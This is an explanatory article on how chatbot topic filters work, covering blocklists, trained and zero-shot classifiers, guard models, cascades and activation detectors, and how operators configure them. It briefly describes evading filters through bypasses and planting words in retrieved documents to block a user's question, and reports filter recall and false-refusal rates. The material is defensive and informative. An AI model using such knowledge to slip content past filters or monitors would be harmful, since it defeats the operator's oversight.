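# Topic filters for chatbots: how software detects banned subjects and how easily it can be manipulated

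## What is a topic filter, and where does it sit in a chatbot?

A topic filter is software that reads messages to or from a chatbot and flags those that touch on a subject on a list. The company that runs the chatbot (its operator) usually writes the list, and the subjects don't have to be dangerous. Cloudflare, a firm that routes and protects web traffic, gives the examples of a healthcare company that needs to flag conversations about patient data and a retailer that wants to know when customers ask about competitors' products. AI laboratories use similar software for subjects such as biology, where some answers could help someone do serious harm.

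Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website, "Which shares should I buy with my savings?" Before the question reaches the language model that writes the assistant's answers, a filter compares it with an entry headed "Investment Advice" and finds a match. The filter returns a sentence the bank wrote in advance, saying that the assistant cannot discuss investments, and the model never receives the question. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, uses a bank like this as its running example. The operator gives each subject a name, a short definition and, optionally, a few sample phrases such as "Should I invest in gold?" The definition is a very short written policy, meaning a plain-language statement of what the operator bans and allows, though other policies run to many pages.

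### The path of a message

A topic filter can check the user's message on its way to the model and the model's response on its way back. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes these steps for Bedrock, the company's service for running language models. If the input check finds a banned subject, the service returns a prepared message and discards the model's work. Otherwise, the service checks the model's response, then delivers it unchanged, replaces it with a prepared message, or masks the sensitive parts. Microsoft also runs both prompts and responses through classifiers in its Azure OpenAI service. Some products check only one of the two. Cloudflare's filter checked only prompts when it launched, and Radwan and Deschamps listed checking responses as future work in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*.

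A model can receive a question even if the filter blocks it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers who build agents (programs in which a model also takes actions with software tools), describes an input check that by default runs at the same time as the model, because waiting for the check would slow every reply. The model may therefore have already used a tool by the time the check flags the question. Developers can change a setting to make the check finish first. This matters much more for an assistant that can move money than for one that only answers questions, where the default just wastes a little computing.

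An input check examines the question but not the answer. A customer might write, "I've just inherited some money, what do people usually do?" That doesn't explicitly ask for investment advice, but the model might reply with a list of funds, which only an output check could catch. Output checks also have gaps. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's filters skip the model's reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI's toolkit applies its output check only to the last agent in a chain, so it doesn't cover text that earlier agents pass along unless the developer adds further checks.

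Products also differ in how much of the conversation a check covers. The input check in *Prompt Templates*, NVIDIA's guide to its topic-control model, covers the whole conversation up to the latest question. AWS lets developers check only the user's input and leave out the earlier conversation. A check limited to the newest message cannot determine whether a follow-up such as "And what about the other one?" is banned, because that depends on what came before it.

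*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives some evidence of what an output check adds. It tests a filter for harmful requests, not a topic filter, but the two occupy the same place in a chatbot. Without the filter, a small language model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts and left 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts unanswered. With an input check, it answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and left 10.8% of the harmless ones unanswered. Another version sent 8.1% of all prompts on to a review of the model's answer. Unanswered harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, while answered harmful ones rose to 5.6%. The harmless prompts came from a test set built to provoke needless refusals, so a bank's ordinary customers would probably run into fewer of them. Reviewing the answer seems to let a filter be less strict about the question, though in this test the model also answered 23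 more harmful prompts.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most current filters contain a classifier, a trained model that gives a text a score for belonging to a category. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any message that scores above it. (Cloudflare's scale for custom topics runs the other way, from 1 to 99 with low scores for a close match, as Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* explains.) Suppose that 100 messages reach the bank's assistant one morning and 10 of them ask for investment advice. That share, 10 in 100, is the base rate. An invented but plausible result might look like this:

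| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for investment advice | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Asks about something else | 4 (false positives) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A false positive is an allowed message that the filter flags, and a false negative is a banned message that it misses. Recall is the share of banned messages that the filter catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are banned, here 8 out of 12, or about 67%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the bank lowers the threshold, the filter might catch 9 of the 10 banned messages but also flag 15 harmless ones. Recall would rise to 90%, and precision would fall to 9 out of 24, or 37.5%.

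Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. A bank can probably tolerate an occasional stray remark about gold. An AI laboratory worried about weapons may prefer to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. These deliberate extra blocks are called a safety margin. Operators can also use a cascade, in which a filter that needs little computing power passes suspicious messages to a slower, more thorough one. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out anything in the domain, and a reasoning model then reviews it. The operator doesn't have to block a flagged message. It can log the message or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

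### Neighbouring safeguards

Chatbots can refuse requests without a filter, because developers train the model itself to turn some down. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. A trained refusal is part of the model and changes only when someone retrains it. A filter is separate from the model, so its operator can change it without retraining the model, or keep it when switching to a different model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an early NVIDIA toolkit, calls trained refusals "embedded" rails and separate filters "programmable" rails.

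The bank's case shows why trained refusals do not make filters redundant. Questions about shares are generally harmless, so there is no reason to train a general-purpose model to refuse them, even though this bank wants them blocked. The bank could forbid them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested that approach on 17,201 artificial examples. GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic questions, reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97, while their best small classifier reached 0.99 on both. The difference is modest, and the comparison favours the classifier because its training examples came from the same generator as the test examples, though Chua and colleagues report consistent results on examples from other models.

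Developers usually use both training and filters to block harmful subjects. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic-language AI system, gives the standard reason, which is that training greatly improves a model's behaviour but cannot guarantee safety. Rebedea and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since superseded, blocked 93% of harmful prompts on its own. Adding their toolkit's input and output checks raised this to close to 99%, but the checks also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The researchers still advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

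Attack detectors, unlike topic filters, look for signs that a user is trying to trick the model, whatever the subject. The customer who asks about shares raises a banned subject without attacking the assistant, while an attacker may want something unrelated to the banned topics, such as the assistant's confidential instructions or a rude poem. Cloudflare therefore scores the two separately, with one score for the likelihood of prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions) and one for each topic on the operator's list.

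Filters for harmful content are more similar to topic filters. They apply a fixed list of harms, such as hate or violence, to conversations on any subject. *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM*, from NVIDIA, contrasts topic filters, whose boundaries the operator sets, with Meta's filter model Llama Guard, which relies on a predefined list of harms. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) attributes harm filters' incomplete coverage of subtle harms and of other languages to rigid categories and finite training data. In practice, the two kinds of filter overlap. Cloudflare's built-in list of unsafe topics includes violent crime, but also "elections" and "specialized advice", which look more like subjects than harms.

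A topic filter can also start from a description of what the assistant is for and treat everything else as off-topic. NVIDIA's banking example does this by default. Such a filter incidentally catches many harmful requests, since they are seldom relevant to a narrow subject such as healthcare policy. Chua and colleagues paired prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with randomly chosen job descriptions for narrow assistants, and one of their classifiers flagged 99% of them. Almost all the prompts in HarmBench are harmful, so this figure doesn't measure false positives.

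### A subject is not an intention

A nurse and a poisoner may both ask, in the same words, how much of a particular drug is dangerous. The knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and a filter that receives only the text must treat the two people identically.

A flagged message is a false positive only if the written policy allows it. If a hospital supplier's policy bans all questions about overdoses, flagging the nurse's question is correct and raises the filter's precision. Good precision and recall therefore show that a filter agrees with its policy, but they don't measure how much harm the policy prevents or how many nurses it turns away.

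Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* tells operators who are defining a banned topic to "describe the user's intent, not just the subject". In its example, "financial advice" matches both a question about index funds and a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report, while "seeking financial advice" matches only the question. The guidance is sound, but "intent" here means what the message asks for, which is in the text, rather than what the person plans to do with the answer. A nurse and a poisoner who both ask about a dose therefore have the same intent in this sense.

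In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this gap with 115 sets of prompts. Each set covers one task in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. They tested chat models, not filters, but the prompts would also be difficult for a filter that judged only the subject. Because the subject stays the same within a set, the filter would have to pass all three versions or block all three. The researchers argue that safety cannot be reduced to detecting dangerous topics.

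Judging a request by its stated intention instead is not obviously better, since people with bad intentions can leave them out. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one version of a question but refused another that asked for exactly the same information. To fix this, they trained later models to focus more on what an answer would enable and less on what the user appeared to want. That favours checking outputs, where the level of detail is visible. But Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers on risky subjects were still unsafe surprisingly often, even without step-by-step detail. Models did much better when they recast the request as a safer task and answered that.

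### From word lists to written policies

The oldest tool is the blocklist, a list of words or phrases that software matches literally against the text. Radwan and Deschamps consider blocklists useful for precise subjects but insufficient, because people get round them easily and the matching ignores context. Blocklists are still used. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one that can hold up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, such as profanity and competitors' names. Statistical topic models, the best known being latent Dirichlet allocation, improved on blocklists by inferring themes from words that tend to occur together, though they took little account of word order. Next came classifiers, which infer the boundary between banned and allowed messages from thousands of examples labelled by people. OpenAI points out that such a classifier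 never receives the policy that guided the labelling, and that a change of policy means training it again.

Language models removed that step because they can do zero-shot classification, which means scoring a text against a category described in words, with no training examples of that category. A language model that judges another model's inputs or outputs, either in this way or after special training, is called a guard model. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so an operator can change the filter by editing the policy. Older methods are still used. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the new model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything.

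### Three senses of "manipulated"

When people ask how easily someone can manipulate a topic filter, they usually mean evasion, where a user deliberately gets banned content past the filter. This is called a bypass or, informally, a jailbreak. A bypass may extract only one tip about a company's shares, while a universal bypass is a single technique that unlocks most of a banned subject.

The operator can also choose topics badly, through carelessness or on purpose. Cloudflare warns that a topic entered only as "finance" would match almost everything from expense reports to pricing questions. The forms that AWS and Cloudflare provide limit the number and length of topics but let the operator choose the subjects. A bank could add complaints about its overdraft fees to the list, and a customer who received the prepared message would have no way to know why.

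Finally, someone can trigger the filter with harmless text. Many assistants fetch documents or search results to help them answer, and some filters check that material as well as the user's message. A stranger who plants the right words in such a document might get a bank customer's ordinary question blocked.

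## How does the software decide that a message is on a banned subject?

Whether a few planted words can block a bank customer's question depends on how the filter classifies messages. This section again uses the example of the bank that bans investment advice, with invented scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Blocklists

A blocklist matches strings of characters. The software usually converts the message to lower case, splits it into words and looks up each word or short phrase in the operator's list. One match is enough to flag the message, so there is no score or threshold. The lookup takes almost no computing power, even with thousands of entries.

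Suppose the bank lists "invest", "shares" and "gold". The filter correctly flags "Which shares should I buy?", but it also flags "My husband shares this account with me". It lets through "Is an index fund a good place for my savings?", which is the kind of question the bank wanted to stop. Blocklists typically make these mistakes because a word can have several meanings and people can raise a subject without using any listed word.

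The results depend heavily on what the software counts as a match. If it searches for an entry anywhere in the text, "invest" also matches "Please investigate a missing payment". If it accepts only whole words, that false positive disappears, but the software also misses "investing" and "investments". The bank then has to add those forms itself, along with common misspellings and translations into every other language its customers use. Each addition can cause new false positives. Adding "funds", for example, would flag every customer who asks about a charge for insufficient funds.

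A blocklist has the advantage that anyone can check its decisions. The software can show which entry matched, and the same message always gives the same result.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses a calculation instead of the list. A small language model splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Messages with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the vector for a question about index funds is close to the vector for a question about shares, even though the two questions have few words in common.

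The classifier then turns the vector into a single score. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number v in the vector by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second formula converts z, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the vector has only three numbers, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.6. A question about shares has the vector (0.9, 0.2, −0.4). Then z = 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69. A remark about the finance team's quarterly report has the vector (0.3, 0.9, 0.2), which gives z = −0.8 and a score of 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags only the question.

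Training software sets the weights. It scores thousands of messages that people have labelled as banned or allowed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The error is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1, so a confident mistake counts more than twenty times as much as a confident correct answer. Developers can also have a language model write the training examples, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers.

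A trained classifier's mistakes typically come from its examples. It learns whatever separates the banned examples from the allowed ones, which isn't always the subject. If nearly all the banned examples mention savings, the classifier may flag a customer who asks for the interest rate on a savings account. If none of them mention cryptocurrency, it may miss questions about buying it. The operator can't find these faults by reading the classifier's weights and has to test for them.

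The score can also overstate the probability that a message is banned, because developers often train on roughly equal numbers of banned and allowed messages. At the bank, only one message in ten asks for investment advice. Suppose that 69% of the messages with a score of 0.69 in the balanced training data are banned, which gives odds of 0.69 to 0.31, or about 2.2 to 1. Allowed messages are nine times as common as banned ones at the bank, so the odds there fall to about 0.25 to 1, and only about 20% of messages with that score would ask for investment advice. The score is still useful for ranking messages, but a score above 0.5 does not mean that a message is more likely than not to be banned.

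### Zero-shot classification by inference

A common way to do zero-shot classification uses natural language inference, a task from language research in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and determines whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is neutral towards "The man is famous". Researchers have trained models on hundreds of thousands of such pairs.

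A topic filter uses the customer's message as the premise and puts the banned subject into a stock sentence, such as "This text is about investment advice", as the hypothesis. The model outputs one number for entailment, E, and one for contradiction, C. The filter converts them into a score:

score = e^E / (e^E + e^C)

For "Which shares should I buy with my savings?", the model might output E = 2.0 and C = −1.0. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^(−1.0) is about 0.37, the score is 7.39 / 7.76, or 0.95. For "Our finance team just finished its report", it might output E = 0.2 and C = 0.6, which gives 1.22 / 3.04, or 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the question about shares. The formula is the same as the trained classifier's, with E − C in place of z, but here the subject is part of the input, so the operator can ban a new subject by typing a different phrase.

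The formula leaves out the neutral answer, so the filter can flag unrelated messages. Suppose a message has nothing to do with investing and the model outputs 4.0 for neutral, −1.0 for entailment and −1.5 for contradiction. With all three answers in the calculation, entailment has a probability of less than 1%. But the filter compares only entailment with contradiction, so the score is 0.62, which is above the threshold. Some newer models avoid the problem because their developers trained them with just two answers, "follows" and "does not follow".

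Protect AI's *Ban Topics Scanner* documents a zero-shot filter in LLM Guard, the security company's open-source toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. The developer supplies a list of topics and a threshold. The documentation's example uses "violence" and 0.5. The scanner returns the text, a pass-or-fail verdict and a risk score. Protect AI provides a matching scanner for the chatbot's replies.

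Speed varies greatly with the hardware. On short inputs, Protect AI measured an average of 416 milliseconds on an ordinary AWS server and 22 milliseconds on a server with a graphics processor and optimised software. A chatbot's user would hardly notice a 22-millisecond delay. Inference models of this kind also need more computation as the list of topics grows, because they compare the message with a separate hypothesis for each topic.

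The score depends on how the operator words the topic, because the model has no other description of it. Protect AI recommends experimenting with longer phrasings. Cloudflare, whose custom topics also rely on a zero-shot classifier, warns against putting several items into one description. A topic entered as "Toyota, Ford, Audi, BMW" matches only prompts about Toyota, and removing the commas doesn't help. The classifier compares a prompt's meaning with the description as a single phrase, so it handles lists poorly.

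A typical mistake of this design is to confuse mentioning a subject with asking about it. A customer who writes "I don't want investment advice, I just need your opening hours" has written a message that is, in a sense, about investment advice. Describing the user's intent, as Cloudflare advises, should help with that message, but not with exceptions. If the bank wants to ban advice about shares but allow explanations of its own savings accounts, a short phrase is not long enough to explain the distinction.

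### Guard models with a written policy

A guard model is a language model, so its prompt can include the whole policy, with its exceptions. Many guard models follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard. Its prompt contains an instruction to check either the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply, a numbered list of unsafe categories with definitions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the categories that apply. Cloudflare's built-in unsafe topics have the same fourteen labels in the same order as Llama Guard 3's, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for code interpreter abuse.

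The operator can also get a score from this short answer. Before a language model writes each word, it computes a number for every word that could come next. If U is the number for "unsafe" and S is the number for "safe", then e^U / (e^U + e^S) is a score between 0 and 1, which the operator can compare with a threshold.

Llama Guard's prompt has room for new categories, but the model was trained on a fixed list of harms. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Llama Guard 3 applies other kinds of rules by adding a category called "Policy Violations" to its prompt and putting an operator's rules there. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), that is high only if both are high. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1% on the paper's test of operators' rules, against an average of 72.1% on six tests of harmful content.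 An operator therefore can't assume that a guard model will apply a new rule typed into its prompt.

Hoover and colleagues trained their own guard model, DynaGuard, to try to fix this. Its policies are lists of rules that can cover any subject, such as "Do not give discounts" or "Do not discuss religion". No standard list of harms includes refunds, but the researchers, who work at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, point to a case in which Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

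To produce the training data, the researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models and combined these into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which an assistant obeyed or broke a policy. GPT-4o labelled each conversation by judging it against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models are most reliable that way, whereas DynaGuard has to judge all the rules at once. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample that the researchers had weighted towards difficult cases. The largest DynaGuard model, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 73.1% on the test of operators' rules.

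That is much better than 13.1% but still leaves many errors. Hoover and colleagues' analysis of failures gives some idea of where guard models go wrong. Qwen3, the general-purpose model from which they built DynaGuard, became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. Their test also includes rules that require counting, such as connecting a customer to a human after the fourth request for a representative, and violations that a model can detect only by combining statements from several turns. Other rules allow something that harm filters usually block, such as anatomical terms at a clinic.

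Long policies are difficult partly because each rule gives the guard model another chance to flag an acceptable message by mistake. Suppose that the model wrongly finds a violation of each rule in 1% of acceptable messages, and that these errors are independent. With 40 rules, the chance of at least one false alarm on an acceptable message is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Real errors are probably not independent, which would make the total lower, but a bank that keeps adding rules should still expect more false positives.

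In OpenAI's toolkit for developers, *Off Topic Prompts* uses a written description of what the assistant is for, rather than of what is banned, and a language model checks whether a message falls outside it. The example describes customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions. The developer chooses the model, such as GPT-5, and sets a minimum confidence, which is 0.7 in the example.

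The sample result in the documentation shows a confidence of 0.85 for a message that wasn't flagged. The number therefore seems to be the model's confidence in its verdict, flagged or not, rather than the likelihood that the message is off-topic. A developer who treated it as a classifier score would misread it. This design typically errs by flagging reasonable requests that the description doesn't mention, such as a customer's question about the shop's privacy policy.

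OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard relies most heavily on the written policy. An operator who disagrees with a verdict can look in the model's reasoning for the policy sentence that led to it, and rewrite that sentence.

### What reasoning adds and what it costs

DynaGuard can reason before answering or answer immediately, depending on a marker at the start of its output. Over seven tests, Hoover and colleagues found an average F1 of 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% without. On operators' rules alone, the figures were 73.1% and 72.5%. A gain this small probably wouldn't justify much delay in a bank's chatbot.

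Reasoning seems to help more when the model is given content unlike its training data. Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, only on operators' rules, then tested it on both operators' rules and harmful content. On harmful content, a version trained on bare labels reached an F1 of 53.2%, and a version trained to reason reached 68.0%. On operators' rules, the two scored almost the same, at 75.9% and 75.4%. The reasoning version also had an extra round of training with 11,000 examples, so reasoning may not explain all of its improvement on harmful content.

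Reasoning can also make a filter worse. Hoover and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, a guard model that other researchers had trained to reason about harmful content. Reasoning raised its average F1 from 75.1% to 81.5% on the six tests of harmful content, but lowered it from 51.1% to 22.0% on operators' rules. One plausible explanation is that the model kept looking for the harms it was trained on, and so approved harmless messages that broke the operator's rule. If so, a bank that bans a harmless subject needs a model trained to reason about policies in general.

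Reasoning before the verdict mainly adds time and computing power. A language model writes one token at a time, so a verdict alone might take two steps, while a verdict after 300 tokens of reasoning would take about 150 times as many. The total time grows by a smaller factor because the model has to process the policy and the conversation in either case. But if the chatbot holds back its reply until the verdict arrives, the user has to wait for the whole process to finish.

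In return, the operator gets an explanation. DynaGuard can also write one after a quick verdict, which takes no extra computation unless someone asks for it. An explanation written afterward can't have influenced the verdict, so it is weaker evidence of what went wrong. It can still help the chatbot correct its answer. When Hoover and colleagues gave DynaGuard's explanations to a small chat model that had broken its instructions and had it try again, the model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

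### Cascades

A cascade avoids most of the computing that reasoning requires, because the slower model receives only the messages that a fast topic check flags. Suppose the topic check uses 1 unit of computing per message, the slower model uses 100, and the topic check flags 5% of messages. The cascade then uses 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per message on average, instead of 100.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's cascade for biology. The topic classifier passes content to the reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, and the monitor assigns it to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats. The most serious category is weapons-related help that has hardly any legitimate use. The next, high-risk dual use, covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, when that help could serve vaccine research as well as an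 attack. General scientific explanations count as low risk. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and its final output, and blocks content in the two more serious categories.

The topic classifier can be crude because the monitor assesses the danger. The classifier can label both a student's question about cell walls and a request for help with a pathogen as biology, and the monitor will then distinguish them.

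The cascade blocks a message only if both checks flag it, so it misses any dangerous message that either check misses. If the topic check catches 95% of dangerous messages and the monitor catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%, of all dangerous messages. Requiring both checks also reduces false positives. If the topic check sends 5% of harmless messages to the monitor and the monitor flags 2% of those, the cascade blocks 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of all harmless messages.

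Both results are correct only if the monitor's 90% and 2% rates apply to the messages that the topic check passes on, rather than to messages in general. Harmless messages that reach a biology monitor are mostly real questions about biology, which are much harder to tell from dangerous messages than questions about holiday plans are. If the monitor flags 20% of these harmless messages instead of 2%, the cascade's false positive rate rises tenfold, to 1%.

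The 0.1% is also an average over everyone who uses the chatbot, so a cascade with a very low overall false positive rate can still be a nuisance to people who work on the subject. Someone who never mentions biology will almost never reach the monitor, but nearly all of a microbiologist's work questions will correctly be sent to it. She therefore faces the monitor's own false positive rate of 2%, which means that about one in fifty of her harmless work questions is blocked.

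OpenAI has published figures for both parts of its biology cascade, which it first measured for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI acknowledges that it prioritized recall and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

The product of the two recalls, 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, is a poor estimate of how much the cascade catches. The topic classifier's recall covers all conversations about biology, and dangerous ones may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult material, including successful bypasses and cases that an earlier version had missed, so it probably does better on ordinary dangerous requests.

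OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the whole cascade, for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had extended the design to cybersecurity by March 2026, with a monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The test again uses difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic, examples from OpenAI's investigators and artificial examples of behaviour not found in real traffic. The last row of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

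| Recall of the whole cascade | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| On users' prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| On the model's output | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall, if misses on prompts and outputs were independent | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The overall recall is higher than the recall for prompts or outputs alone, so a conversation presumably counts as caught if the cascade flags either one. If misses on prompts and outputs were independent, the cascade would miss both in 12.3% × 10.3% = 1.3% of biology conversations, but it misses both in 5.2%. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as outputs seems to raise recall only from 79.8% to 80.6%. The same models check both, so a weakness that makes them miss a prompt probably often makes them miss the output too. An operator who adds the same kind of check at another point in the conversation will therefore probably catch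 fewer of the remaining cases than an independent check would.

The biology figure of 94.8% can't be compared directly with the 80% from the year before because the tests differ. OpenAI claims only that the new monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-stage design and repeats that assessment.

For the topic check, the newer systems GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and its successor Astra use two types of classifier and send a message to the monitor if any classifier flags it. This raises recall. If one classifier missed 5% of dangerous messages and another independently missed 10%, only 0.5% would get past both. More harmless messages also go to the monitor, which uses more computing power, but the system blocks them only if the monitor also flags them.

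### Detectors that read the chatbot's internal activations

The additional topic classifiers in Sol and Astra use the model's activations instead of text. Activations are long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each of its internal layers while it processes a conversation. They already contain much of the information that a separate classifier would have to extract from the words. A small detector can apply the same kind of weighted sum to the activations as a trained classifier applies to its vector. This takes very little extra computing, because the chatbot produces the activations anyway. OpenAI also uses such detectors while the model is writing its answer. If a detector finds signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore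 only delays the answer briefly, provided that the separate check gets it right. The main drawback is that activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and adjust the detectors for each model separately. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations, so it can't build such a detector.

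## How is a filter set up, and who can change or abuse it?

An employee of the bank can ban investment advice by filling in a form, without supplying training data or writing code. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering product, she types a name, a definition and, if she wants, up to five sample phrases of at most 100 characters each. She then chooses, separately for users' messages and the model's responses, whether the filter checks them and whether it blocks what it finds. AWS's *GuardrailTopicPolicyConfig* sets the maximum at 30 topics. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* limits the definition to 200 characters in the Classic tier, the older version of the filter, and 1,000 in the Standard tier, which AWS introduced in June 2025. To use the Standard tier, the bank has to let AWS process messages in more than one of its regions, which may matter if the law restricts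 where customers' data can go.

Cloudflare allows 20 topics, each with an English description of 2 to 50 characters. The filter scores every prompt for its relevance to each topic, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The operator writes a rule that blocks or logs prompts scoring below a chosen limit, or makes the sender pass an extra check. Cloudflare's labels for these limits can mislead, because the limit of 50 it calls "permissive" blocks more prompts than the limit of 20 it calls "strict".

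Bedrock's operators have no such threshold to adjust. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes the trace, an optional record of what the filter found in each message. For a harm such as violence, the trace includes a confidence level, but for a banned topic it gives only the topic's name and the action taken. If the filter flags too much, the bank's main remedy is to rewrite the topic's definition.

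### Drafting a definition

Suppose the employee's first draft is "Anything to do with money or investments". Nearly every message to a bank has to do with money, so the filter would block much of what the assistant is for. It might still miss a customer who wants to buy a flat and rent it out, since that question mentions neither money nor investments. A better draft would be:

"Questions asking for advice, or statements giving advice, on whether to buy, sell or hold shares, funds, bonds, gold, cryptocurrency or other assets that can lose value."

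This fits within the Classic tier's 200-character limit. The table compares the likely results of the two wordings. These are guesses from reading the definitions, and the bank would have to test them.

| Message | What the bank wants | First draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which shares should I buy?" | Block | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Why did you charge me £3 for a transfer?" | Answer | Probably blocks | Answers |
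| "Which of your savings accounts pays the most interest?" | Answer | Probably blocks | Probably answers |
| "Is it worth buying a flat to rent out?" | Block | May miss | Probably blocks |
| "How do I close my share-dealing account?" | Answer | Blocks | Uncertain |

The better draft covers both questions and statements because Bedrock applies the same definition to the customer's message and the model's response. Cloudflare's recommended phrase, "seeking financial advice", describes only what the customer does, so it suits a filter that scores prompts but would poorly describe an answer that recommends a fund.

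Copying a vendor's example isn't always safe. AWS offers a sample definition of investment advice that covers guidance on allocating money to generate returns or reach a financial objective. Taken literally, that includes the question about savings accounts, which this bank wants its assistant to answer. The bank has to decide what it counts as investment advice before it can write a definition, and its managers may never have discussed the flat example in the table.

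AWS also tells operators not to write exceptions or negatives, such as "All contents except medical information". It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a filter that estimates how closely a message's meaning matches a description can easily fail to account for the word "except". "Medical information" is the most specific phrase in that definition, so medical questions might match it best, even though the operator meant to allow them. The definition also gives the filter no particular subject to detect, since the banned content could be anything from a recipe to a football score.

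For the same reason, the filter needs a description of the messages rather than a command such as "Block all content about cryptocurrency." This depends on the filter's design, though. NVIDIA trained its topic-control model to follow instructions. In NVIDIA's example, the model is told to be polite and not to talk about travel, and it labels a question about Barcelona's most popular beach as off-topic.

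Names cause a different problem, because a message can mention a company without being about it. If the bank bans "statements about Northfield Bank", an invented competitor, the filter has to decide whether to block "Can I move my mortgage from Northfield?", which is mainly about mortgages. AWS recommends a blocklist for names. But according to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, its word filters support only English, French and Spanish, so a Polish bank that follows the advice is using a feature AWS doesn't support in Polish. Cloudflare rates a list of three company names as acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with its warning against lists.

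Bedrock has no field for examples of allowed messages, so the bank can't add the savings question as a counterexample. It can use its five sample phrases to cover banned questions that the definition might miss, such as the one about the flat. If the bank needs many exceptions, a guard model with a longer written policy is probably a better choice.

Trivial changes in how a topic is written can change whether a filter flags a message. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a user scored one message about bagels and cream cheese against several spellings of the same topic. The score was 0.60 for "food & drink", 0.47 for "food and drink", 0.12 for "Food and Drink" and 0.01 for "Foods & Drinks". With a threshold of 0.5, only the first spelling would have flagged the message. The test used a single message and a small model,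 so the effect may be weaker in current products, but an operator should test the exact wording it plans to use.

### How one setting changes another

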